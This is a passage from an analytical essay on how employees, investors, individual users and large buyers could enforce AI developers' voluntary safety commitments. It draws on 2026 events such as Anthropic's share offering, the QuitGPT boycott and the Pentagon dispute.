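Resignations can weaken later protests by far more than the number of people who leave. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would protest a breach regardless of what others did, 150 more would join once 80 had protested, and another 400 would join once 200 had. The protest would grow from 100 people to 250 and then to 650. But if 30 of the first 100 had already resigned, only 70 would protest, which is too few for anyone else to join.

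A resignation can also persuade people. If the same 30 explain their reasons so well that ten of the hesitant 150 become willing to act regardless, 80 people start the protest and it reaches 620. The two public replies to Coxon suggest something like this can happen. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have been especially damaging because they stopped departing employees from explaining their reasons but did nothing to keep them at the company.

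Coxon and Wang are both on the July 28 list of signatories. Within about ten weeks, he had resigned and OpenAI had fired her. Two people out of more than 1,100 don't establish a trend, but these two were unusually willing to speak, and neither can now join a protest as an employee.

People who leave one developer often join another. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. If concerned researchers keep making that move, Anthropic's staff will become better able to punish a breach and OpenAI's less able. Such moves might partly explain why Anthropic's employees signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, though the signature of Anthropic's chief executive probably encouraged them too.

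Dismissals, whatever the reason for them, also increase what other employees can expect to lose by speaking up. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that raising a concern outside the team carries a 1% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $20,000. If the engineer hears about the October firings and raises that estimate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $100,000. In laboratory experiments, leaders who could identify resisters had a similar effect on the people watching.

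Vague rules probably deter people more than strict ones do, because employees who aren't sure what METR may see have to be cautious and may withhold information the company would have been happy to share. Hadfield and Weingast thought that a ruler should be able to learn what counts as a violation before acting. Employees need the same protection if they are to monitor the company.

### Concessions

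Employees have sometimes succeeded. Google's employees won a pledge that lasted more than six years, and OpenAI dropped its exit agreements after they became public. Former employees also helped change OpenAI's plans in 2025. Twelve of them asked a judge for permission to support Musk's lawsuit against its restructuring, and others signed an open letter calling for the nonprofit to keep control, Fortune reported that April. The next month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

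In that dispute, the former employees' testimony mattered because officials had the legal power to block the plan. Employees had different advantages in the other two victories, since Maven was worth little to Google and the exit agreements affected the staff's own property. Employees defending a safety test that delays a valuable model to protect strangers would have none of these advantages unless a law required the test.

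Some later decisions may also have been concessions to employees. Altman's September promise to outside evaluators came after months of alarm among the staff, and Anthropic paused new releases six days after the November report of unrest. But the Hugging Face incident alone could explain the promise, and Anthropic's leaders had their own reasons for caution. Internal messages showing what executives expected their employees to do would be much better evidence than the timing of these decisions.

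### Making joint action easier

A conditional pledge addresses the fear of acting alone. In the rent strike, a tenant who strikes alone loses 1, while a joint strike leaves each tenant 4 better off. A tenant who signs a pledge that binds only if both sign gets 4 if the other signs and 0 otherwise. Signing is therefore worthwhile even if the other tenant probably won't sign, and it remains so if the landlord raises the cost of striking, as long as the cost stays below 5. The pledge helps meet one condition for enforcement, that each punisher expects the others to act, but it doesn't help reveal a breach or make people care about one.

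*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on a forum, applies the idea to AI. Researchers at seven American and Chinese companies would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for some months once enough of their peers had promised the same. A website would show how many had signed at each company, with the companies' names disguised. The proposal also warns that foreign employees on some visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. That makes the pledge much riskier for them than for their American colleagues, even when everybody acts together.

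The number of signatures that triggers the pledge is hard to choose. If it is too low, the company can replace the people who stop work, and if it is too high, the pledge never takes effect. At OpenAI, a trigger of 1,000 would not be met even if all 394 signatories of the July letter joined, and signing that letter required almost nothing of them. A pledge among the few dozen people who run a company's training systems might be more realistic. In a small team, each person can see that the pledge depends on them, so fewer would leave the sacrifice to others.

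Anonymous but verified signatures help with the same condition by letting people count their allies at less risk. Almost a quarter of the July signatories on the first day (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, even though executives at their own companies had signed. The share would presumably be higher for a letter that threatened those executives. But anonymity can also make signatures less convincing. An engineer who learns that 200 colleagues have signed may also need to know whether any of them are on the team that matters, and a leader may doubt that unnamed people will stop work. The organisers could publish counts by team, provided the teams are large enough to hide individuals.

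Whistleblower protection mainly helps stakeholders detect breaches. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act bars developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The act protects only people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on a product team who notices that a test never took place may have little protection. The act also doesn't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

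A right to report is also different from a right to stop work. American labour law protects many employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions, even without a union, but much less clearly protects those who protest about harm to the public. Employees who strike over a skipped safety test would have a stronger claim to protection if the test also protected the people working on the model, as some security measures might.

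Joint action across companies could make a protest more damaging, because a developer can't easily replace its engineers if those at rival companies refuse to take their jobs. It also counters the leaders' argument that keeping a commitment only helps a less careful competitor. The February and July letters show that employees of rival companies can find one another and agree on a text quickly. But people who leave in protest need somewhere to go, so a refusal by rivals' staff to fill vacancies would have to allow for hiring those people.

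Confidentiality rules are a more immediate obstacle. Balesni's work on common limits required extensive contact with people outside OpenAI, and the company fired him for mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not that decision was fair, employees who want to coordinate with people at another developer now need to know what they may discuss. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A published list of permitted subjects, such as whether a required test took place or the company met its own standard, would let employees compare commitments without revealing how anyone's models work.

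## Investors and customers as punishers

Customers and investors might seem better placed than employees to punish a breach of a safety commitment, because cancelling a subscription or selling some shares usually risks much less than protesting, which can lose an employee their job. Leeson's *Government, clubs, and constitutions* (2011) gives a general reason to expect private organisations to keep their own rules better than governments do. If his argument applies to AI developers, their safety commitments could be self-enforcing, without anyone organising a protest.

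### Leeson's argument about clubs

Leeson, an economist, uses "club" for any private body that sells membership under a set of rules. Settlers in the American West formed such clubs to govern land, mining camps and wagon trails before the US government arrived. He thinks clubs follow their constitutions because their owners profit from doing so, clubs compete for members, and members can choose the club whose rules suit them.

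When a club breaks its rules, members leave and its owners lose the fees those members paid. But a government's income depends on how much its citizens produce. If citizens have agreed on rules that give them more leisure and less output, the government gains by breaking those rules, because it can tax output but not enjoyment.

An AI developer is like a club when it promises its customers privacy, but more like Leeson's government when it promises to protect people who aren't its customers. Its revenue depends on how useful its models are and how soon customers get them. A law firm that pays for a chatbot gets the same service whether or not anyone tested the model's ability to help build a biological weapon. The developer's owners therefore profit from running the test only if enough customers, staff or investors care about it for some other reason. A reputation for safety may well be worth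 money, but a company can keep that reputation after a breach if nobody discovers it.

Leeson also relies on competition, because members can leave a club that cheats them for a better one. Switching costs let owners get away with some cheating, but less when there are more rivals. Chatbot users seem able to leave quite easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of how people choose AI assistants, asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price increase. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor and about 15% that they would stop using AI tools altogether, so about a third would leave over an extra $5 a month on a $20 plan. The sample is small, and the question was hypothetical.

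However, competition enforces only the promises that customers care about. If they mainly want the best model as soon as possible, a developer that stops to run a test loses business. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors in its share filing that the business will lose to rivals unless it develops AI that builds better AI (recursive self-improvement).

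The last part of the argument is that people who join a club for its rules tend to agree on what would violate them, so they can threaten to leave together. This would help with the disagreements that make breaches of safety frameworks so hard to punish. The best evidence that users sort themselves this way comes from early 2026, when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose to the top of the App Store as OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had refused. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's mission and its market may fit together better than critics had assumed.

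But one of the limits Anthropic had defended was a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and American users could easily imagine being surveilled. They have less reason to choose a chatbot because its developer tests it for biological weapons risks. Sorting also weakens as a product spreads, because hundreds of millions of users may have little in common except wanting a good chatbot. Leeson notes that people can judge compliance more easily when an organisation does only a few things. A developer that wanted its customers to enforce its commitments might therefore do better with one plain promise, such as no release before an outside test, than with a long technical framework.

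### What investors can withhold

Investors can vote, refuse new funding, sell their shares or sue. At the two leading independent developers, the votes are worth little.

Because Anthropic's founders control a majority of the votes on most matters, the company told buyers of its public shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share follows the public vote if most of the founders can't agree, and that it disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company. So public shareholders could influence votes one day, but probably only after a serious split among the founders. Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*,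 preferred shareholders elected one of the board's seven directors before the offering.

OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, though it owned only about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft. Unlike the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors, the foundation has a financial stake in the company. This gives it some reason to favor fast growth, since a higher share price would pay for more of its charitable work.

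Refusing new funding is a stronger threat, but how strong depends on when the firm needs money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so it won't need to please investors for a while. It may need them again later, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI is more exposed. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). But investors were hesitating because of its losses and flat revenue, and there is no sign that they also demanded safety conditions, though they presumably could have.

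Some investors are also suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares around the offering, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Either could hurt Anthropic without much help from anyone else. But both earn more as suppliers when Anthropic trains more models, so they would profit as suppliers and as shareholders from any growth that a breach might bring.

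An investor who sells shares takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys them. Large sales can still lower the price, which makes future fundraising more expensive and reduces the wealth of staff and founders. But if only safety-minded investors sell, other investors can buy the shares slightly cheaper. The finance scholars Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in 2021 that such ethical selling had changed companies' cost of capital too little to affect their investment decisions.

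Lawsuits need the least coordination. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. At Anthropic's offer price, that is about 24,100 shares, which one wealthy donor could buy for a safety group. Such suits are hard to win because courts defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest.

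Shareholders can also sue if a company misled them about its safety practices and the share price fell when the truth came out. Anthropic has some protection here because its S-1 filing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In 2021, after two crashes had killed 346 people, a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Such suits may make other boards more careful, but they are a poor way to enforce a promise to prevent a disaster because they come after it has happened.

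### When a breach raises the share price

Most investors want their shares to rise in price, and a safety breach could raise it. For example, a developer worth $1.5 trillion might skip a promised test and release a model two months early. Suppose investors think the head start adds 2% to the company's value, or $30 billion. They also think skipping the test adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company, an expected loss of about $15 billion. The shares should rise, because the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by about $15 billion.

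If the same disaster would do $10 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm to them is $100 billion. Shareholders can ignore this because the law limits their losses to what they paid for their shares. They would object to the breach only if they thought it raised the chance of disaster by more than about 2%, however much harm the disaster would do to others.

An investor who owns a slice of every company has more to lose, because the disaster would also hurt the other companies. Suppose those companies are worth $60 trillion and the disaster would reduce that by a tenth. The 1% chance of disaster then costs their shareholders $60 billion in expectation, on top of the $15 billion at the developer, against a gain of $30 billion. Large index funds are in roughly this position, so they have a financial reason to oppose reckless releases. But they usually can't sell a company that is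 in the index, and at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders.

Even an investor who owns only the developer's shares would dislike a breach that led to costly lawsuits, drove away customers or provoked strict regulation. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. Investors might also worry that leaders who hide a skipped test would hide bad financial results. These penalties have to be large to deter a breach, because the company may never get caught. If the chance of discovery is one in four and the breach is worth 2% of the company's value, the penalty has to exceed 8% of that value to make the breach unprofitable on average.

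### Anthropic's share offering as a test

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build AI that it had called dangerous, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation to attract investors. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

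Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway, at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The initial sale came to about $81 billion, the largest offering on record. Banks then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion.

The price then moved a lot. The first day's figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the second day's come from Zinner. The next two come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the last comes from *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

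| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer | $83.00 | |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 4 | About $120 | About +45% |

The share prices, including the low of $73.85, don't show whether investors cared about the accusations, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without the statement. The Nasdaq index fell 2.3% on the first day of trading, and technology shares had been falling for weeks. A first-day gain of 17% is close to the average for American share offerings since 1980. Large investors would also have placed most of their orders before the statement appeared. Price swings this wide would hide an effect of 3%, which would be worth about $45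 billion.

Investors also learned little new from the statement. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, and it had discussed catastrophic risk in its filing. Share prices respond to new information, so they might not have moved even if every investor had agreed with the signatories. Investors who agreed may not have bought any shares, which would leave the company with owners who had read the warnings and were not concerned by them.

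The statement had the same weakness as several of the employees' letters as a way of coordinating punishment. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the online name Beff Jezos. Max Tegmark, who wants development to slow down, also signed. They could agree that Anthropic didn't deserve its reputation, but were unlikely to agree on what it should do to earn one. The signatories also didn't ask investors to refuse the shares or to set conditions for buying them.

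In the same fortnight, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day news came out that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause probably didn't cause the rise, which continued a rally from the previous week, and the news may have come too late to affect that day's trading. But the shares were higher still on December 4, so investors evidently didn't punish the company severely for slowing down. This counts against any executive's claim that shareholders would never tolerate a pause.

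Researchers could run a better test if a source that investors trust reported a specific breach on a day with little other news. They could then compare the change in the developer's share price with the changes in its rivals'. Such comparisons may become easier, since OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially filed for its own offering, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### Boycotts by individual users

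A user who quits a chatbot on their own loses almost nothing if a rival is about as good. Unlike the lone challenger in Weingast's game, the user doesn't risk retaliation. But one subscription makes no difference to the company, so a user who finds switching even slightly annoying can leave the boycott to others. Organisers therefore have to recruit millions of people who each know that their own choice won't matter.

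The largest attempt so far is QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT that began in January or early February 2026. According to Analytics Insight's *AI Outrage Sparks 'QuitGPT' Movement as Users Ditch ChatGPT Paid Plans*, it started after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. Activists also objected that US immigration authorities used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. OpenAI's Pentagon deal at the end of February then brought in many more people. The organisers' own counts grew as follows:

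| When | Number claimed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 17,000 | Analytics Insight |
| Later in February | 700,000 | Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* |
| March 2 | 1.5 million | Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* |
| Early March | 2.5 million | FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* |
| Some months later | More than 4 million | *Raving Against the Machine* |

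These numbers overstate how many customers left, because the count of 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that cancelling a subscription was one of several boxes people could tick. The commenter also wondered whether free users who left might be helping OpenAI, since it spends money answering their questions.

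App store data are better evidence that some people acted. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that American users uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate after the Pentagon deal, and that downloads fell by 13%. But few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day, so four times the usual number may still be a small share of its users.

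OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so 2.5 million was less than 0.3% of them. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, the company would have lost $600 million a year. That is 1.2% of its annualised revenue at the end of November, and a larger share of its smaller revenue in March. Landymore reports that revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed flat for two months, which insiders blamed largely on a disappointing new model. Customers can clearly hurt OpenAI, but they seem to have done so more in response to a weak product than to months of campaigning.

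Similarly, in 2025 some users deleted the language-learning app Duolingo after the company's chief executive announced that it would be "AI-first" and rely less on contractors. He later conceded that the reaction had slowed growth a little, but Duolingo still had about 40% more daily users that quarter than a year earlier.

Lost sales may be the wrong measure of a boycott's effect, however. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies gave in more often when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, particularly if they were already in some trouble. He argues that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. A developer that is about to sell shares or is struggling to raise money might therefore respond to a campaign that hardly affects its revenue.

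Boycotts also work better when customers can easily switch and the demand is simple. A Guardian column excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) argued that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could buy a different brand of coffee. But TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* suggests that a chatbot is harder to give up than a drink, because people have built it into their work. In 1995 German motorists, who could fill up at another station, boycotted Shell over its plan to sink an oil storage buoy, the Brent Spar, in the Atlantic. Shell dropped the plan within weeks, under pressure from governments as well. Greenpeace, which led the campaign, later apologised for greatly overestimating the oil left on board. Customers who can't check the facts may punish a company because of a mistake, and an AI developer's internal safety tests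 are much harder to inspect than a buoy.

### Large buyers

A company that pays $30 a month for each of 50,000 employees spends $18 million a year, as much as 75,000 people on $20 monthly plans. To cut a developer's revenue by $1 billion a year, a campaign would need about 56 such companies or 4.2 million individual subscribers. The heads of purchasing at 56 companies could meet in one room, and each would notice if another broke an agreement, though competition law may restrict what they can agree to.

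Large buyers, unlike individual users, can also negotiate. A bank could refuse to sign unless the developer promised to complete certain tests before each release, tell the bank if it skipped one, and let the bank cancel without penalty. That would turn part of a voluntary framework into a contract the bank could enforce in court. The bank might want such a clause because a model that leaks data or ignores instructions could harm the bank itself. It would have less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit others, and it might well prefer to get the new model sooner.

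In the clearest case of a large buyer using its power, the buyer punished a company for keeping its safety commitments. During a dispute in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company kept its limits on how the military could use Claude. *Pathways to AGI* explains that the label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar firms that worked with the government from working with Anthropic. The Pentagon didn't have to persuade other customers to join in, because it could threaten them too.

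Anthropic didn't give way, and the Pentagon applied the label. In August a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind. The case suggests that a developer can withstand even a very powerful customer if it has enough others and can go to court. Leaders who wanted to ignore safety-minded customers would also have other customers to rely on.

### How the groups compare

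The entries below are rough judgments about a typical leading developer that has skipped a promised safety test:

| Group | What it sees | What it mostly wants | What it can withhold | How many must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who train and release models | The missing test, often before release | Good work, valuable shares and, for some, safety | Skills that are hard to replace | Perhaps a few dozen |
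| Other staff | Internal news and rumours | Much the same | Labour | Hundreds or thousands |
| Large investors and suppliers | Private briefings, mostly about finances | Growth without a ruinous scandal | New money and computing equipment | A handful |
| Ordinary shareholders | Public reports and news | A higher share price | Demand for the shares; they can also sue | Very many to move the price, one to sue |
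| Large business and government customers | Their own trials and whatever their contracts require | Capable, reliable models | Contracts worth millions | Dozens |
| Individual users | News | A good, cheap chatbot | About $20 a month, or nothing | Millions |

Staff are the people most likely to see a breach, and large investors and customers are the outsiders who would need the fewest allies to punish it. Outsiders would usually depend on someone inside to tell them about a breach, but what they ask about also matters. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's executives briefed major investors before the offering to ease their concerns about slowing revenue growth. An investor being briefed could have asked whether the company had completed every test it had promised.

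One group's response can also change what another group wants. An engineer with $2 million in shares might expect an early release to raise their value by 1%, or $20,000. But if large customers' contracts let them cancel over a skipped test, and investors expected those cancellations to lower the share price by 5%, the engineer would stand to lose $100,000 once the breach became public. The engineer would then have a selfish reason to insist on the test, even without caring about the strangers it protects.
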